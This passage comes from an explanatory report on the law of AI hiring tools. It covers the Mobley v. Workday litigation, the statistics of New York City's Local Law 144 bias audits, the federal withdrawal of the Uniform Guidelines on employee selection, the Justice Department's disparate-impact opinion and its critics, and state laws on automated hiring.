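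Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, did take part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool wouldn't know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. Unless the vendor could be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

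Mobley lost on several other points. Lin held that he had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself and Workday only screened him. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She also dismissed a claim that Workday had helped employers break California law, but let him amend it.

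At that stage Lin had to treat Mobley's factual allegations as true and ask only whether the claim was plausible. She thought 100 rejections across many industries, some sent in the middle of the night, pointed to a common cause. This is weak statistical evidence. If each application has a 3% chance of leading to an interview, about 5% of people who send 100 applications will get no interviews, and a platform used by millions will have many such people. But a shared score can also produce long runs of rejections. If ten employers each pass 30% of applicants, about 3% of people will fail all ten screens when the employers judge independently, compared with 70% when they all use the same score and cutoff.

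### The age-discrimination collective

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim. The collective goes back to September 24, 2020, and covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

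One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday objected that employers can switch its AI features on or off, and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin answered that whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40 is a question the whole group shares. But she applied a lenient standard, close to plausibility, and the only immediate consequence was a notice to applicants. Workday could ask her to break up the collective once both sides had exchanged more evidence.

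In July 2025, Lin included people scored by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired. She approved a plan for notifying applicants that December.

Journalists often cite the figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications. Workday estimated that this many applications had been "rejected using Workday" and offered the number as a reason not to send notices. It covers all rejections on the platform, many of which may have involved no AI score.

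### Where the case stands in late 2026

*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to flag applicants. She also let claims under California law proceed for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but the claims of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remained.

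Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September that the plaintiffs now want to represent classes of applicants. The age collective includes only people who choose to join, whereas a class could include everyone who fits its description.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings Workday made in response on November 10, 2026. One opposes the classes, which Workday says would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

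Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants can therefore be rejected or hear nothing on Workday's platform without its AI, but the AI may still have an effect. The plaintiffs joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their experiences can't be used to estimate how often each kind of employer rejects people over 40. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants before and after each employer switched a feature on. But Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on causation. Graduation years, which Lin suggested using to send the notices, might be a rough substitute for ages.

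### What the case has decided about validity

Lin's rulings so far concern whom the plaintiffs may sue, which claims may proceed and who should receive notice of the lawsuit. She has not ruled on validity. The plaintiffs haven't yet proved a disparity, so Workday hasn't had to show that its scores are job-related.

If the race and sex claims get that far, a vendor that counts as an employer under the agency ruling would presumably have to prove that its tool is job related and consistent with business necessity, a burden vendors have usually left to their customers. The Guidelines' rules on validity could then apply to the vendor directly.

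Workday said in the case that it does not "otherwise assess or predict applicants' likelihood of success in a role", which would make that defence awkward. An employer that interviews the "strong" matches and ignores the "low" ones is acting as if the grade does predict success. The employer might argue that the grade reflects skills the job requires, but it would need a job analysis showing that the posting lists the right skills, and evidence that the software finds them accurately in a résumé.

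Workday's other arguments could also cause trouble for its customers. It says two companies built the three disputed features, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. If that is right, a class action may be unmanageable, but the same differences would make it hard for one customer to rely on another's validity study.

The age claim has advanced furthest, but it may never produce a ruling on the Guidelines, which do not cover age discrimination. Under the age statute, an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is generally easier to prove than business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under that statute. Lin disagreed, but a higher court could adopt their view and end the claim without considering whether the scores predict anything.

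### What New York City's audit calculates

New York City took a different approach in Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

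The auditor compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with each other, and combinations such as Black women and white men. If the tool passes or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's, as under the Guidelines. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates:

scoring rate = share of the group with a score above the median of the whole sample

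impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest group's scoring rate

If two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread and averages 0.25 standard deviations apart, the overall median lies halfway between the averages. About 55% of the higher-scoring group and 45% of the other group score above it, so the published ratio of these rates is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is about 0.63.

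A comparison at the median can also miss a difference in spread. If two groups have the same average but one group's scores are more spread out, half of each group scores above the median and the ratio is 1.00. In the earlier example, where one group's standard deviation was four-fifths of the other's, the ratio at a strict cutoff was about 0.55.

The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that tests for disparate impact, which is only the first step of the legal test under Title VII. It does not require evidence of validity. An auditor can test for disparate impact with applicants' scores, race and sex, but a validity study also needs records of job performance. Two tools could have the same impact ratio of 0.95 even if one tool's scores correlate 0.30 with performance and the other's have zero correlation.

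Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without violating the law, though publishing it will give a plaintiff's lawyer useful evidence under Title VII. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it would not address the age claim in *Mobley* or the claim about gaps in employment.

Pooling makes the results harder to interpret. The city lets an employer rely on an audit that combines several employers' data if that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose a tool passes 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30% of white and 21% of Black applicants for office jobs, giving impact ratios of 0.75 and 0.70. If 200 of 1,000 white applicants and 500 of 1,000 Black applicants want warehouse jobs, and the rest want office jobs, the combined audit would show almost no gap, because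 40% of all white applicants and 40.5% of all Black applicants pass.

A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). An employer should ask the auditor for separate results for each type of job.

### Do employers comply?

In *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large check for published audits, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The investigators found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

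The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions can conclude that it has nothing to publish, and an outsider can't easily check. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean either that the employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply. The Guidelines apply more broadly, to any measure used as a basis for a decision.

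Employers have also had little reason to fear enforcement. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and applicants rarely know that software scored them. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right place.

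The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The difference is probably too large to result only from the auditors judging borderline cases more strictly.

In its response to the audit, the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including looking for violations without waiting for complaints. That could lead to stricter enforcement, but the agreement is weak evidence that more employers now comply.

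### An audit, a validity study and a technical report

A vendor may answer a request for evidence with a bias audit or with a technical report, which is the vendor's own account of how it built and tested the tool. Neither replaces a validity study, although a good technical report may contain one.

| Question | Local Law 144 audit | Validity study | Vendor's technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do groups get different results? | Yes, by race, sex and the two combined | It should report each group's average scores | Often, at a cutoff the vendor chose |
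| Does the score predict job performance? | Not examined | Yes, in a criterion-related study with a sound criterion | Sometimes, usually for other employers' jobs |
| Does it predict equally well for each group? | Not examined | Yes, if the groups are large enough | Possibly, if the vendor pooled enough data |
| Does the evidence apply to this employer? | Only partly, if the auditor pooled data | Yes, if the employer ran it on its own staff | Only if the jobs and applicants are similar |
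| Who did the work? | An independent auditor | Often the employer's or vendor's psychologist | The vendor |

The audit has the advantage of being independent, public and repeated every year. A validity study is often none of these, and an employer may keep a disappointing one to itself. A city could combine the two by requiring employers to publish the validity coefficient, sample size and criterion next to the impact ratio.

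A technical report is useful to the call centre mainly as a source of claims to check. If the report gives a correlation of 0.25, the call centre should ask which jobs it came from, what the criterion was, whether the figure is raw or corrected, and whether the vendor has changed the model since. A vendor that can't answer has given the call centre little more than the promotional literature that section 9 of the Guidelines rules out.

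## Do the Guidelines still count at the end of 2026?

Four federal agencies adopted the Guidelines in 1978, each in its own regulations. Since then two have removed them, a third has called them unconstitutional, and the EEOC is close to rescinding its copy. An employer's duty to justify a score that has a disparate impact comes from Title VII itself, so it would remain even if the last two agencies also removed the Guidelines.

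| Agency | Its regulation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC | 29 CFR Part 1607 | Sent a rescission to the White House for review in October |
| Labor Department | 41 CFR Part 60-3 | Rescinded its copy, effective October 26 |
| Justice Department | 28 CFR 50.14 | Its own lawyers call the Guidelines unlawful |
| OPM, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission | 5 CFR Part 300 | Removed its references to the Guidelines, effective July 31 |

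### How the federal agencies withdrew

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the disparate-impact theory. In September 2025 the EEOC gave its staff until the end of the month to close pending charges based only on disparate impact.

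People whose charges the EEOC closed could still sue, but without an agency investigation. That loss is serious in a dispute about software because an EEOC investigator can demand an employer's scores and selection records before anyone files a lawsuit, whereas a rejected applicant may not know that a model scored the application.

In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) changed its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, to carry out the same executive order. Because Congress had never written disparate impact into Title VI, the department could remove it by changing its own rules. Congress did write it into Title VII in 1991, so in employment law the agencies can withdraw only their guidance.

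In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The office replied on June 9 that they were not.

OPM then changed its hiring regulation through an interim rule that took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. OPM kept the requirements that federal hiring procedures be job related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. The federal government therefore still requires more of its own hiring managers than the Office of Legal Counsel would require of a private employer.

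The Labor Department used its copy of the Guidelines to check federal contractors under a 1965 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed that copy along with the rest of the contractor rules.

The EEOC is withdrawing its copy of the Guidelines in two parts, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains. The larger part covers how to measure adverse impact and prove validity. The agency planned to rescind it in November 2026, effective January 2027, and has not invited public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the rescission had gone to the White House. By early December there was no news of a published final rule.

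The other part is the duty to keep records, which the EEOC can't change without first proposing the change and taking comments. Until it finishes, the duty remains. The White House's regulatory review office renewed its approval of the recordkeeping rule on June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, and the approval now runs until June 30, 2029. The EEOC had requested this routine renewal under the previous administration, so it is weak evidence of current policy. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the EEOC estimates the burden at 15.4 million hours a year for about 1.85 billion job applications. That is roughly 30 seconds per application.

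### The Justice Department's argument

The Office of Legal Counsel begins with the dilemma in *Ricci*. An employer whose test produces a racial gap can keep the test and risk a disparate-impact suit, or change it because of the gap and make a decision based on race. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers constantly face this pressure. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and on this view it also forbids pressuring employers to do so.

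The opinion uses constitutional avoidance to interpret the 1991 provision and does not conclude that the provision is void. Under this rule, a court that can fairly read a statute in two ways should choose the reading that raises no constitutional problem. Under the opinion's reading, a disparity matters only as evidence of hidden intent, and an employer would be liable only if the circumstances pointed strongly to intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), and the opinion applies that reasoning to employment.

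Three limits on disparate-impact claims follow from this reading:

- **Job-relatedness.** Selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", and an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
- **Causation.** A plaintiff must identify the particular practice and show that it caused the disparity, starting with the first complaint filed in court.
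- **Alternatives.** A plaintiff must also prove that another available practice would serve the employer just as well, with less disparate impact and no greater cost or burden.

On this view, the Guidelines fail the first limit because they call for employers to validate procedures that are already presumed to be job related. To show how heavy the burden is, the opinion counts the items that section 15 marks as "essential" in a validity report: 34 for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It also objects that section 4C makes employers identify which stage of hiring caused a disparity, when the statute gives that task to the plaintiff.

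Some of this criticism is fair. An employer can't know whether the Guidelines require a validity study until it has compared its results by race and sex, so the Guidelines do make employers think about race. Chance alone will also produce some apparent disparities. If an employer makes five independent comparisons between groups, each at the 5% significance level, there is a 23% probability that at least one will be significant even when selection ignores race and sex.

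The count of essential items is less persuasive. An employer that runs one kind of study completes only one list, and any competent researcher would report much of what the longest list requires, such as the sample size, the dates and a description of the criterion. The opinion cites *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* as an example of the costly litigation that the Guidelines cause, but the employer won that case with a validity study.

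The Department of Justice's press release, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, describes employers as liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, but it omits the validation defence. Section 3A of the Guidelines, which the opinion itself quotes, treats a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. An employer with a large disparity therefore complies if it has a good validation study.

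### Would the presumption cover an opaque score?

The opinion never mentions algorithms. Its examples of presumptively job-related procedures are background checks, aptitude tests, knowledge tests, SAT scores, high-school graduation requirements and blind auditions. Most people know roughly what an SAT score or a diploma represents, but a machine-learning score from 1 to 100 may combine thousands of inputs that neither the recruiter nor the vendor can explain.

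The general wording is broad enough to include such a score, though, because it covers selection procedures without exception. A vendor can nearly always offer a plausible explanation for its scores. The call centre could say that its vendor fitted the model to the ratings of past agents, and an employer using a language model could say that the model compares each résumé with the job description. Both explanations are rational, but neither shows whether the scores predict performance.

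The presumption tests whether the employer's reason is plausible. For a traditional requirement, that is sometimes a tolerable substitute for evidence, because a judge can use common sense to decide whether a bus driver needs good eyesight. Common sense doesn't help a judge evaluate a model's weights, and "We trained it on our own employees' performance" would sound like a good business reason even if the model were as badly overfitted as the one with 1,999 useless inputs.

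A plaintiff might overcome the presumption by finding something absurd in the model, such as points for owning a dog or sending a PDF. That would require access to the model, and under the opinion's second limit many cases would end before the court ordered the employer to provide it. The 1991 Act's exception for decision processes whose elements can't be separated might help such a plaintiff, but the opinion does not discuss that exception.

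The theory that a disparity matters only as a sign of hidden intent is also poorly suited to software. A model can learn to penalise short-lived jobs, and so reject more Black applicants, without anyone at the vendor or the call centre intending it. Those applicants would have no claim under this theory, whereas the Guidelines would require the company to show that the score predicts performance, regardless of intent.

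The statute's wording on alternatives already gives employers a reason not to look for one, and the opinion would strengthen that reason. A company that compares two models and keeps the one with the greater impact creates evidence that could be used to infer intent. It could avoid creating that evidence by buying a score and asking no questions. With an opaque score, the opinion would therefore likely reward ignorance, though presumably this was not intended.

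### What the critics say

Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII was never limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They accuse the Justice Department of relying on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, while disregarding how the majority resolved the conflict in that case. They consider *Callais* a poor guide because it concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing voting districts. They also say the department offers no evidence that disparate-impact law pressures employers to make race-based decisions.

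The text of the 1991 Act supports the critics on the presumption. It requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, and Title VII defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. If courts presume that every selection procedure is job related, the employer has nothing to demonstrate until the plaintiff rebuts that presumption.

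The standard itself also looks too low. Even *Wards Cove*, which Congress considered too favourable to employers, held that an insubstantial justification was not enough and required a practice to serve legitimate employment goals "in a significant way", which is a stricter test than "convenient". The Office of Legal Counsel also presumes that aptitude tests and high-school diplomas, among other procedures, are job related, although these are the two requirements the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. The opinion attributes that ruling to Duke Power's history of segregation and the timing of its new tests, which it says together suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the Court accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had no such intent and still ruled against it.

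Besides Scalia's concurrence, the opinion has support from *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case in which a majority of the Supreme Court warned that disparate-impact liability without adequate safeguards could lead to quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. The opinion takes much of its language about "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" from that decision. Yet the same majority upheld disparate-impact claims in housing, and said that they help to counteract disguised hostility and also unconscious prejudice, which is not intentional. The opinion is more convincing as a forecast of what the present Court might decide than as an account of what earlier Courts decided.

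For now, the opinion binds only the agency that asked for it and is neither a judicial finding nor a change in legislation, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Applicants can still sue under Title VII. The opinion does not address age discrimination, because age classifications receive much less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. It therefore does not directly help Workday against the age claim in *Mobley*.

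An employer that stopped validating its tests probably could not defend itself today by pointing to the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. Title VII protects employers that relied in good faith on a written interpretation or opinion of the EEOC, even if the agency later withdraws it or a court finds it wrong, but the Office of Legal Counsel is not the EEOC. The defence could succeed if the EEOC formally adopted the presumption as its own interpretation. That would be a much bigger change for applicants than rescinding the Guidelines, because the defence could defeat private lawsuits as well as government ones.

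The former officials call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated tools create unjustified barriers. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the test for any screening device under the 1964 Act is the same: whether it measures what the job requires. She concedes that existing law doesn't address every risk from AI, and treats it as a stopgap until Congress passes something better.

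### What weight can a judge still give them?

In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court gave the EEOC's earlier guidelines "great deference". Judges are less likely to use that phrase after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide independently what the statute means, though they may still learn from an agency's experience.

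*Loper Bright* changes less for the Guidelines than for most federal regulations, because the Guidelines never had the force of law. In its statement for the 2026 regulatory plan, the EEOC notes that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Courts have long been free to disagree with it on anything else. In *Guardians*, 44 years before *Loper Bright*, the appeals court in New York already treated the Guidelines as something to consider but not as conclusive.

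An older test remains, from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which gives an agency's view weight according to how persuasive it is. A judge looks at how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and how consistent it has been. The Guidelines do fairly well on thoroughness, since four agencies wrote them after receiving more than 200 comments, and until 2026 they did very well on consistency. Their reasoning is strong on checking a formula with new data and weaker on borrowing research from other workplaces.

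Rescission would weaken the case for following the Guidelines, because a judge would be relying on advice that the agencies that wrote it had withdrawn. But the EEOC's new position has to pass the same test, and it contradicts what the agency told employers for 48 years. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion cites *Loper Bright* for the point that an agency's interpretation is permissible only if it is the best one, and a judge can apply that standard to the opinion as well.

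Courts can also apply much of the content of the Guidelines without deferring to them. *Albemarle* remains binding precedent, and the Supreme Court's objections to the paper mill's study apply whether or not 29 CFR Part 1607 exists. In 1991 Congress tied the employer's defence to the decisions before *Wards Cove*, which include *Albemarle*. Expert witnesses can rely on the Standards and the Principles, which no federal agency can rescind.

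The National Law Review says it is unclear whether courts will still find the Guidelines persuasive, and argues that employers would lose a "safe harbor" and a roadmap. They would certainly lose the roadmap, but the Guidelines were never much of a safe harbor, because the agencies refused to approve procedures in advance and private plaintiffs could always challenge a study in court. A company that validates its score today should keep the study, since it may need it years from now before a judge who still looks to the Guidelines. The same article warns that discarding records because a rule has lapsed could lead to penalties if a claim is pending or expected.

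### The Montgomery County case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the way Montgomery County, Maryland, selects pupils for its sought-after school programmes. The families who sued say the district adopted its criteria, which don't mention race, to change the racial mix at the expense of Asian American children.

The case matters to employers because the Justice Department's opinion depends heavily on the claim that a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. The opinion cites *Callais* for this claim, along with Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a similar case from Fairfax County, Virginia. A dissent has no legal force. If the families win on broad grounds, the claim could become law for public bodies, and a city that chose one hiring model over another because of its impact ratio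 would face more legal risk.

A ruling against the school district would affect private employers less directly, because they are bound by Title VII rather than the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which restrains governments. Lawyers would nevertheless argue that intentional discrimination should mean the same thing under both. They would also use the ruling to attack the third step of a disparate-impact case, in which an employer can lose for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. A ruling for the school district would weaken the Justice Department's premise just as much and make it easier to defend the search for a less discriminatory model.

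The disparate-impact provision of Title VII is not before the Court, so no outcome in the school case can repeal it. The justices also will not decide what counts as evidence of validity. The case is about why an institution chose its criteria, while the call centre would have to show that its score predicts good work even if nobody doubted its motives. A decision is likely by the summer of 2027.

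### What state laws ask for

Title VII lets states go further than it does, unless a state law would require or permit something that Title VII forbids. Executive Order 14281 directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, and a second order, in December 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Neither order can itself override a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court. Its best argument would be that the state was pushing employers into race-based decisions.

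Few of the state laws on hiring software ask whether a score is valid:

| Law | Main duty | Does it ask for validity evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI amendments to the Human Rights Act | Avoid discriminatory effects and disclose the use of AI | No study required |
| Colorado, 2024 AI act as passed | Take reasonable care against discrimination and assess the system every year | Measures of the system's performance, but not specifically of job performance |
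| New Jersey, disparate-impact rules | Justify a practice that has a disparate impact | Yes in a dispute, but with no set method |
| California, civil rights regulations | Show that a selection practice with adverse impact is job related | Yes, and they have adopted the Guidelines |
| California, privacy regulations | Tell applicants and let them opt out, with exceptions | Indirectly, as a condition of one exception |

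Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, and from using postcodes as a proxy for such a group. It also requires them to give notice that they are using AI. An older Illinois law on video interviews requires consent. It also requires employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if the employers rely only on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview. The disclosure rules in both laws do not require a score to predict anything.

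Colorado's 2024 act was the broadest of these laws. As passed, it required employers using high-risk AI to maintain a risk-management programme and complete an annual impact assessment, including the measures used to evaluate the system's performance. A vendor could meet the requirement for performance measures with a figure for how well its model reproduces recruiters' decisions, which is almost no evidence of how well applicants would do the job. In 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, while they debated rewriting the law, so employers should check the current text before relying on the original duties.

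New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025, and they cover automated hiring tools. If a tool has a disparate impact, the employer must justify it with evidence rather than speculation. The state had already warned employers that they can be liable for a tool someone else developed. The rules don't prescribe a type of study, but a criterion-related study would be an obvious way to meet them.

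California comes closest to preserving the federal system. Its civil rights regulations have long adopted the Guidelines by reference, citing the 1978 text, and they allow a selection practice with adverse impact only if it is job related and consistent with business necessity. Amendments that took effect in October 2025 explicitly apply the regulations to automated-decision systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. California law also covers age and disability, so employers there have to check for problems that the federal Guidelines do not require them to look for.

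From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will also generally require larger businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, including hiring decisions, to offer people a way to opt out. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The regulations don't define "works" by a correlation or a type of study, but an employer with no evidence of validity would have a hard time defending its use of the exception.

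If the EEOC completes its rescission in January 2027, the Guidelines will stay in California's regulations until the state changes its own rules, because California adopted a dated version of the federal text. A call centre that recruits in California could still have to meet the 1978 standards for its applicants there, even after the agencies that wrote them have abandoned them.
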